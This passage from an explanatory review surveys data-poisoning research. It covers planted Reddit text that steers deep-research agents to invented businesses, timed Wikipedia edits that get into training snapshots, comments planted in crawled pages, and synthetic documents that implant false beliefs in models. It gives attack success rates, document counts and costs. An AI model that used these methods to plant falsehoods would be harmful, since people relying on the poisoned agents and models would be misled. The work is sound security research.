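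One likely reason the admission did not help is that search systems often return only a short extract, and an extract about symptoms may not include a confession from elsewhere in the paper. People also missed the signs. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* described bixonimania as an emerging condition. *Cureus* retracted it on 30 March 2026 after *Nature* contacted the journal, and *Nature* published the story that April.

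### Thirteen words and a research agent

Stoner was more worried about agents than about chatbots, because an agent can act on false information as well as repeat it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied agents that turn a question into a series of web searches and write a report with citations from the results. They counted how often attacks succeeded over many questions. They found that the searches often lead back to the same few pages, so a single page can still influence a report that draws on many searches.

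They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin, and most of the questions were rewordings of one another. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content. Many of these pages came up again when the wording changed. STORM retrieved 163 of them for at least two questions on the same topic, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

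The paper's abstract names Reddit and Wikipedia as examples, but Reddit supplied far more of the user-written pages, 54% to 71% depending on the system. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied 6% to 9%, so Wikipedia cannot have made up more than about 1.6% of everything an agent retrieved. The choice of questions largely explains this. People ask Reddit which dating app to use, and they would be more likely to find Wikipedia if they asked when a battle took place.

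To test an attack without misleading anyone, Zhang and colleagues altered the search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live sites. Their program added a sentence recommending an invented product or business only when the results included the chosen page. In the main test, the agent received only the short extract that a search engine displays under each link, typically about 25 words, and the added sentence was about 13 words.

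In one example, the question was about Mexican restaurants near Austin, and the planted text recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. Co-STORM's report named several real restaurants and then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", citing the Reddit page. The table shows the results across all topics when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
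|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Share of those runs in which the report named the invention | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Share of all reports that named the invention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Share of all reports that cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

No report named the invention unless the agent had retrieved the page, so the share of all reports that named it is the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate after retrieval. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or 0.307.

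The abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cited the planted text, but those figures match the share that named the invention among runs that had retrieved the page. Among all runs, 22% to 37% named it. In Indicator's *Show tell how to poison AI research agents*, Harold Triedman puts the success rate at 20% to 40%, which is a fairer summary.

The 13 added words made up about a third of the altered extract, so they were far more prominent than they would be in a long discussion. On the live web, a search engine selects which words of a page to display and might leave out the planted sentence, whereas the experiment assumes that the sentence appears whenever the page does.

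Another test avoids this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit discussions, typically 1,000 words long, with about 130 words added at the end. The researchers altered three pages per topic. When the agents retrieved at least one of these pages, they named the invention in 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with those for one altered extract and find only modest losses. Three altered extracts are a closer comparison, and they produced rates of 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. Using whole pages therefore lowered the rates by 9 to 12 percentage points, but the agents still often repeated an addition that made up less than 4% of the text they had received.

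In an interview for 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said the agents behaved this way partly because they use similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy, which is much the same explanation as for the fabricated Wikipedia passages. The subject also mattered. After retrieving the altered page, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance service in 67% of its reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%, and STORM never named the cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be more sceptical of an unknown currency. The figures are rough because each topic had only a handful of runs.

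The study has the controls that Stoner's test lacked, but it leaves out the moderators and editors who might remove a false text before a search engine indexes it. The researchers also chose which pages to alter by checking what the agents had retrieved, while a real attacker would have to estimate this from ordinary searches. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 repeated plain false claims only somewhat less often than GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model might lower the rates without bringing them near zero.

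Zhang and colleagues only counted the sources that the commercial agents cite, because attacking the agents would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157), which cited the same YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times. OpenAI's Deep Research cited such pages in only three of 748 citations. It may avoid them when searching, or it may read them but not cite them, in which case a planted text could still influence a report.

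After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying to manipulate chatbots through the forum, and changed their rules. In response, the researchers ran a larger simulation with 460 questions from people considering supplements with little evidence behind them, and planted recommendations for a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 of the questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. The rate was probably lower because the questions covered many different substances, so the agent returned to the same page less often.

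## Getting a false edit into a training snapshot

Volunteer editors undo most obvious vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so few readers see it. But developers of language models usually work from snapshots, which are dated copies of the whole encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes these for download and does not let developers crawl the live site. A snapshot contains whatever an article said when the copying program reached it. A false sentence copied at that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live article ten minutes later.

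In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how often an attacker could deliberately get a false edit into a snapshot. They call the attack frontrunning because the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot is taken, leaving editors too little time to react. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

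A bad snapshot can also remain in use for years. The chatbot that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2024 still searched a copy from December 2018, including any vandalism in it.

### Too early or too late

An attacker who wants a short-lived edit in a snapshot must make it before the program copies the article, but an earlier edit gives editors more time to undo it before the copy. The best timing is a compromise between the risk of missing the copy and the risk of the edit being undone.

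Carlini and colleagues expressed this as an average over all N articles:

share of edits kept = (1/N) · Σ_i m_i · (1 − r_i)

Here m_i is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and r_i is the chance that an editor undoes the edit before the copy. The highest value they could reach was 0.065, so they estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles if there were no other obstacles.

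"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how quickly Wikipedia edits are reverted. The researchers considered it unethical to make edits themselves, so they searched Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 for the phrases editors use when they undo something. About 32% of the reverts they found came more than an hour after the edit.

The estimate is much lower than 32% because the team counted every doubtful case against the attacker. Wikipedia copies its articles on a regular schedule, so an outsider can roughly predict when a given article will be copied, but the team could only narrow the time to a range. They treated an edit as successful only if it was made by the start of that range and would have lasted until the end, so some edits that would have been copied count as failures.

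Timing an edit still greatly improves its chance of entering a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues report that editors took 2.5 hours on average to deal with vandalism, and Wikipedia made two snapshots a month at the time. An edit made at a random moment that lasted 2.5 hours had about a 0.7% chance of being in a snapshot, roughly a ninth of the estimate for a timed edit.

Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 6.5% in practice. An attacker would have to try to edit every article, which means millions of edits, and Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses. They also chose the best compromise with hindsight, from the same data they used to measure it, though they think an attacker could come close by studying more of the history. But they assumed one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try the same article again. The figure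 is more useful as the chance that a single edit to an average article gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could corrupt.

That estimate is probably too low for a fabricated article of the kind studied in the search experiments. The revert times come from edits that somebody noticed and undid, and many must have been crude. An editor who sees an obscenity removes it at once, but a date changed from 2016 to 2015 looks like any other date. Edits that nobody has undone are missing from the data.

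Reverts were much slower in a newer count by a Wikimedia engineer. In May 2026, xcollazo (2026) examined 467 million reverted edits from all of the Foundation's sites in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*. Editors or bots had undone 55% of them within 48 hours, 70% within 30 days and 87% within a year. In 35% of cases, the revert came in a later calendar month than the edit. Those edits were still live when a new month began, which is when Wikimedia starts a snapshot, so they didn't have to be timed toLine up with one.

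Most of the difference comes from what each side counted. The engineer treated an edit as reverted whenever the page later returned to exactly its earlier text, whether or not anyone had called the edit vandalism. The count also includes the Wiktionaries, Wikimedia's dictionaries, some of which have late-revert rates above 95%, presumably because of bots. So 35% is far too high an estimate for false statements in English Wikipedia, but it does suggest that slow corrections are common enough to matter alongside well-timed vandalism.

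### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The share of articles an attacker could have poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier targets than English.

In these figures, small Wikipedias are more vulnerable mostly because the timing of their snapshots is more predictable, rather than because they are short of editors. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker can more easily work out when the program will reach an article. Large editions such as Spanish and Italian had results close to those for English.

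A low estimate does not necessarily mean that an encyclopedia is well guarded. The team narrowed down each copying time by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot. Where people edit rarely, this leaves a wide range of possible times, and the cautious method then produces a very small estimate. This partly explains the low estimates for Slovak and Slovenian, which are not known to be well guarded.

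Developers also depend more on Wikipedia in these languages, since there is less other text. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on the 104 largest language editions of Wikipedia. A false article in a small language therefore has a better chance of entering the training data, and there is less accurate text to counter it.

### Random order or a waiting period

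Both of the remedies that Carlini and colleagues propose make an attacker keep the false text online for longer.

The simpler defense is to copy the articles in random order. A vandal could not then predict when a particular article would be copied, and would have to keep the edit in place for the whole run to be sure of catching it. If the run lasts 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert a false edit, the edit would be live for only about a tenth of the run (2.5/24), so roughly 90% of articles would be safe from a single edit.

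The other remedy is to delay releasing the snapshot and first apply any corrections that trusted editors make during the delay. On the English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues found that editors had dealt with half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so a one-day wait would cut the surviving share from 50% to 10%. The corrections must come from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove true statements or restore false ones.

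Neither remedy would stop someone who used several accounts to keep restoring the false text, and both work less well for neglected articles and for languages with few editors. More importantly, both rely on somebody recognising the edit as false, so a one-day wait would not catch a plausible error that takes a year to find.

The 2026 count also suggests that the waiting period is less effective. By that count, waiting 48 hours would catch 55% of the edits that somebody eventually undoes, and waiting 30 days would catch 70%. The share of deliberate falsehoods caught could lie anywhere between the two studies' figures, or below both if the falsehoods are well written.

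### What Wikimedia has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the weakness, and the researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out. Wikimedia does not appear to have adopted either remedy, but it has changed how it produces snapshots.

On 12 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to release a new kind of export, mark the old full-text files as deprecated and drop the mid-month snapshot, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It gave stability, not poisoning, as the reason. The old system often skipped revisions because of errors, while the new one maintains a continuously updated copy of every revision. The Foundation's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes a daily check of recent edits and a monthly check of the entire history. These checks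 find missing or garbled revisions, but they do not catch a false statement that was copied correctly.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* sets out the checksums that now accompany each file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file after publication. It doesn't detect frontrunning, because the false text is already in the file when Wikimedia computes the code. Carlini and colleagues recommended checksums against a different attack, in which someone buys an expired web address and replaces the image that a dataset links to.

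Halving the number of snapshots halves an attacker's opportunities in a year, but an edit that gets in stays in the newest snapshot for a month. Previously, a cleaner copy followed in less than three weeks. The old system will keep producing "pages-articles", the file of current articles that dataset builders commonly download, so much training text may still come from the process that Carlini and colleagues studied.

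The new exports let careful developers impose their own waiting period. One of them contains every past revision of every page, so a developer could pick, for each article, the latest version that had stood unchallenged for a week or a month. The text would be slightly older, and selecting it would take a lot more computing.

Since May 2024, Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, has supplied each article with a revert risk score, a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the latest change. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers can wait for the next version when the score is high. The score is a rough guide. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 earlier edits tried to simplify one cell of a table about the 2024 Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance of a revert. A customer who rejected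 every edit scoring above 50% would have skipped this apparently harmless one, and might still accept a plausible lie, which may well score low if editors tend to miss it.

Customers can also see whether Wikipedia is still hiding a new article from search engines, which it does until a volunteer reviews the article or 90 days pass. A developer could leave out hidden articles, which would help against newly invented subjects, but unreviewed articles would pass this filter after 90 days.

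### Hoaxes that last for years

Timing matters only for text that editors will soon remove. A falsehood stays in every snapshot until somebody notices it. Stoner's paragraph about a card-game championship was presumably in every snapshot for more than a year.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied hoax articles from across Wikipedia's history, meaning articles about people, things or events that do not exist. A later survey, *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), reports that editors identified 90% of the hoaxes within an hour and that about 1% survived for more than a year. The study measured these times from when a volunteer reviewed and approved the page, so even the hoaxes that editors caught quickly had passed a first check.

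The 1% is a minimum because the study could include only hoaxes that somebody had found. An undetected hoax looks like an ordinary article. When Kumar and colleagues asked people to tell hoaxes from real articles, the participants were not particularly good at it.

Most hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. The median hoax in this group had 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for similar real articles, and only 1% had 100 or more. The survey concludes that most hoaxes are ineffective, since a hoax needs readers to deceive anyone. This reasoning doesn't apply to training data, because the copying program takes articles regardless of how many readers they have, and a hoax with few readers is less likely to be noticed and corrected.

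There is little sign that such articles are numerous. Elebiary and Ciampaglia's *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses a public list of hoaxes that got past the volunteers who check new pages. Most dated from 2005 to 2007, and the numbers fell from 2008 onwards. Wikipedia may have become better at screening, or people may not have found the recent hoaxes yet. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) presents a dataset of 311 proven hoax articles, compared with millions of real ones. It also mentions an earlier collection of 1,300 articles about real subjects that editors had marked as hoaxes because some of the facts were invented. These partial fakes resemble the altered passages in the search experiments and are presumably harder to spot than articles about wholly invented people.

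### A shrinking share of the training text

Wikipedia's share of the text used to train language models has fallen sharply. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied over 75% of the words for the original BERT in 2018 and 1.5% of the Pile, an open dataset from 2020. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models. This last figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it counts documents rather than text. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

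Graf and colleagues concluded that an attacker might do better to target the rest of the web. They considered comment sections, where anyone may be able to add text to someone else's page, and estimated on how many crawled pages a planted comment would reach a training corpus.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The software that extracts the page's text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
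| The page passes the corpus's filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The last rate, 0.055, is the product of the pass rates of three filters. Simple rules on things like length and repetition pass 28.8% of pages, a test for English passes 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passes 47.1% of what is left.

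The team replaced some of the comments on archived pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. The first step therefore measures how many pages display comments, not how many would accept one from a stranger or a bot. Spam filters and moderators would surely make the second number lower.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but this comparison makes the comment attack look stronger than it is. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, and would add only a few dozen words to each, while Wikipedia's 0.067% consists of whole articles. A more realistic campaign would aim for 250 comments, the number of documents that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000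 pages to get that many comments into the corpus. For a single false fact about one subject, one lasting edit to the right Wikipedia article looks like much less work.

The filters do little to stop fabricated articles, which are written to look like real encyclopedia entries. Graf and colleagues note that developers often train quality classifiers to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or educational material.

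In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of programs that opponents of AI run to waste crawlers' time or feed them errors. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a released training dataset. One of the tools produces computer code with deliberate mistakes. In a sample, 66.5% of its documents were defective, yet 93.6% passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% for genuine code. The filters checked the form of the text, not whether it was correct. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. These cases are early evidence of such attacks, though on a very small scale.

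Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, as one would expect from a model told to keep the meaning.

### What planted comments did to models

To see whether such text changes a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then tested each model on new questions and counted how often it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. Models trained on clean text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

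The next table shows by how many percentage points the planted text raised that figure, before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The percentages in the headings are the share of the training text that was planted.

| Weights | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
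| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text clearly affected every model. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, the lowest share tested, the effect grew with model size, probably because the larger models were also trained on more text. In the paper's training setup, that share was about 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

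Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. At the lowest dose, more remained in the largest model, about a fifth, but that is 2.3 points, which could easily be chance in a test with 20 questions for each pair of companies.

Graf and colleagues also planted the same claims without speaker or question-and-answer labels, the version closest to ordinary prose. In the largest model, this raised the preference by 18.2 points before tuning and lowered it by 0.3 points afterwards. That result does not show that tuning removes the effect of false articles. The researchers tested the tuned models in a chat format, which looks more like the planted dialogues than like the unlabelled text, so the model may have kept the association without showing it there. The models are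 also very small by current standards, and a vague preference between two manufacturers may not behave like a false date or place of birth.

### Text that counts more than once

*MegaWika 2* found that many developers don't give every document the same weight, so Wikipedia's 0.067% share is not a fair measure of its influence. Wikimedia Enterprise encourages model makers to repeat Wikipedia several times in their data, citing a Washington Post report that the Pile did so. Five repetitions would raise Wikipedia's share of a corpus like Dolma 3 from 0.067% to about 0.33%, and the model would train on each false sentence in it five times.

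*Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes how developers use Wikimedia text for later training and testing as well as pretraining. If a test takes its answers from the same snapshot as the training data, a model that has learned a false date from that snapshot will be marked correct for repeating it.

Even a corrected share for the whole of Wikipedia would be a poor guide to the risk for one subject. The web contains so much about Boeing and Airbus that an altered Wikipedia article would be one of thousands of sources. For a village or a minor politician, the article and the websites that copy it may make up most of the model's training text on the subject. A false edit is also more likely to last through the next snapshot and the one after it in the neglected articles on such subjects.

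## What false documents do to a model in training

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and training on a sentence raises the probability of the words in it. A false sentence in the training corpus therefore counteracts the true sentences on the same subject. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the true and false answers to a question.

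### The log-probability comparison

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, write the comparison like this:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A positive ΔLL means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative ΔLL means the opposite. Papers in this field call such a preference a belief.

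Suppose a model asked for the fastest animal gives "cheetah" a probability of 60% and "tiger" 3%. ΔLL is then log(60/3), or 3.0. If further training changes the probabilities to 20% and 40%, ΔLL falls to −0.7 and "tiger" becomes the more likely answer.

A rough rule shows why repetition matters. Imagine a model that trains on n_true copies of a sentence with the right answer and n_false copies with the wrong one, and has no other information. Its prediction error is smallest when the two probabilities match the two shares of the text, which gives:

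ΔLL = log(n_true / n_false)

Real models also draw on related text and on what they learned earlier, so the rule is only a guide. But it suggests that a count of false documents is of little use without a count of true ones.

### When answers flip

Churina and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, in continued pretraining, which is further training of a finished model on plain documents, often to bring it up to date. The researchers used GPT-5 to generate plausible wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, then checked them. The training text presented the true or false answers in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. In one false encyclopedia entry, hockey players hit a small rubber "ball" instead of a puck. The training text covered only 52 subjects.

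| Share of the training text that was false | Replies that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Typically, another 25% to 35% of replies matched neither answer, and that proportion changed little as the false text increased. The models had mostly switched from the right answer to the planted one rather than simply becoming less certain. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for cases where the false share is 50% to 100%, but its detailed results support that figure only when the share is at least 90%.

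The counting rule predicts a tie at a 50% share, but the models gave the false answer in at most a third of replies, probably because their original training still favoured the truth.

The flips tended to be sudden, coming after long periods of little change. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, although its settings allow for up to a million. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays hidden until it passes a threshold. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since ΔLL can fall steadily from 3 to just above zero without changing which answer the model prefers.

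Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify the false answers. Models that had trained for 300 steps or fewer gave coherent but false explanations, such as that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. They conclude that the training had rewritten the models' internal representations and not only their outputs.

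The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The prompts gave the model an answer to justify, and a small model may well invent a reason for any answer. The later breakdown could be general damage from thousands of training steps on 52 subjects. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, also fell sharply, despite the abstract's statement that overall performance did not suffer. Further training without false text lowered those scores only modestly, so the falsehoods probably contributed to the drop.

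The effect was weaker when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian. The models still gave fewer correct answers, but they more often gave an unclear reply instead of the planted answer.

### Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a much larger model and more varied text. They studied how to plant false beliefs on purpose, which can be useful in safety research, but an attacker could write the same kind of documents.

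Researchers planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chatbot model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote and revised news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. Finally, they trained the chatbot on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

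The main runs used 40,000 false documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Writing them cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. In a separate test with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

Less plausible claims needed more text. After training on 10,000 documents, the model largely accepted plausible claims, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, and subtler technical ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, when questioned directly. For obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, belief kept rising as the number of documents grew to 40,000. The original model's probability for the false answer predicted success well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests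 (1 would be perfect prediction). An implausible claim starts with a high ΔLL, so training has to lower it further.

Churina and colleagues found that concrete, widely known facts shifted the most, which seems to contradict this. But their false answers were all plausible and close to the true ones, such as a tiger instead of a cheetah, and even a very well-known fact can have a believable false alternative.

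The documents don't all have to be different. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents and kept the amount of training fixed, models believed the more plausible claims just as much, but believed the obvious falsehoods less. Belief in one obvious falsehood fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 repeated documents replaced 40,000 different ones. A developer who repeats Wikipedia in the training data would therefore also strengthen any plausible falsehood in it.

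The researchers also edited the documents to see what made them effective. The documents were much more effective when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all.

Varying the documents did not change the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much better at using the claim in other contexts. Documents in varied formats also worked better than plain expository text. An encyclopedia article states its claims directly but comes in only one format, so a forger who used only encyclopedia articles might change a model's direct answers more than its reasoning about related subjects.

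### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned to repeat a claim or had absorbed it more fully. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. It generally used the false temperature, even in the budget estimate, where temperature matters because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

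The beliefs also persisted when challenged directly. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. When Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, the model usually kept to it and often argued back. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, did no better when given up to 1,200 tokens to think critically.

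A false claim in the prompt was much easier to correct than one learned in training. The model used the prompted claim in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues put the claim in the instructions, not in a retrieved passage, so their result only indirectly compares training on a fabricated article with retrieving one. It is still consistent with the expectation that false training text is harder to undo.

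Training instilled obvious falsehoods less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a statement is true from the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classed most of the planted claims as true. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers built probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. A false article about a recent election or a minor politician would probably fall into one of these two groups.

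In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, the copies held to their false facts more firmly than models that had the fact only in the prompt. As a side effect, the copies became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up "Ondari River". Their scores on three standard capability tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

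### A false answer that rarely changes a decision

A model that always gives the false answer to a direct question may still rarely act on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) showed this with a game about capital cities.

Researchers trained eight models on repeated statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on matching true statements. Neither set contained text about the game.

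The game uses eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a program picks the city that best fits the answers. The answers for any two cities differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the result. The program follows a fixed rule, so its choice can change only if the model's answers change.

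The table gives the averages of five runs per model. "Direct" is the share of direct comparisons in which the model preferred the false capital.

| Model | Direct, false training | False city chosen, true training | False city chosen, false training | Right city chosen, true training | Right city chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
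| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but training on false statements made them choose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in the game. With 4,000 false statements per country, the increase was still only 4.5 to 17.2 points in the six models tested.

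The game's tolerance of errors explains some of the gap. The false city can beat the true one only if the model favours it on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the false city wins a tie-break. But much of the gap was there before the program made its choice. On a single separating question, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

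The form of the question probably matters more. In the direct test, the model completed a sentence about a country's capital, much like the sentences it had trained on. To answer a yes-or-no question about four cities, it has to use the fact in an unfamiliar way.

Another of Tian and Rizoiu's tests supports this. They asked three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on false capitals for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the false city's currency or continent for 63 of 231 questions when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they gave just the final answer. The models could reason from the false capital once they had written it down. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning might therefore be more vulnerable to a planted fact than one that answers immediately, though nobody has tested this on a large model.

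Slocum and colleagues' model used its false beliefs in related tasks much more readily than these models did. It was also larger than any of them, but the training text is a likelier explanation. In the best-documented runs, Tian and Rizoiu repeated a few sentence templates, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was what led the model to use a claim in other tasks.

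Training on false documents also caused errors with no obvious connection to the planted fact. Gemma-2-9B chose the right city 26.4 points less often, but the false city only 10.3 points more often. If a model answers some questions as though the capital were Paris and others as though it were Berlin, those answers together may point to a third city.

### A right answer can hide the damage

Tian and Rizoiu also trained the two smallest models with 500 false statements per country. The training text contained 465 true statements about each country, so the counting rule predicts a near tie. Each model ranked the false capital above the true one in 18 of 33 cases and below it in the other 15.

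For the 15 facts the smallest model still got right after training on false documents, the true capital's lead in log-probability was only 0.15 per token, making it 1.16 times as probable per token. After training on true documents, the lead for the same facts was 18.4, or about 98 million times as probable. For the 18 facts the model got wrong, the lead fell from 16.4 to −0.30.

A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have shown no problem with those 15 facts. In the game, however, they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which training on false documents changed the model's choice from the right answer to the false one.

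The false training was also hard to undo. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but won the game only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models with no false training scored 88.4% after the same correction.

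That experiment is an extreme case, because a fabricated article usually leaves the true ones in place. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, correction restored the direct answers, and the score in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some of that small loss may have come from the extra training. Both results are for one model with 1.5 billion weights.

### The bushfire posts

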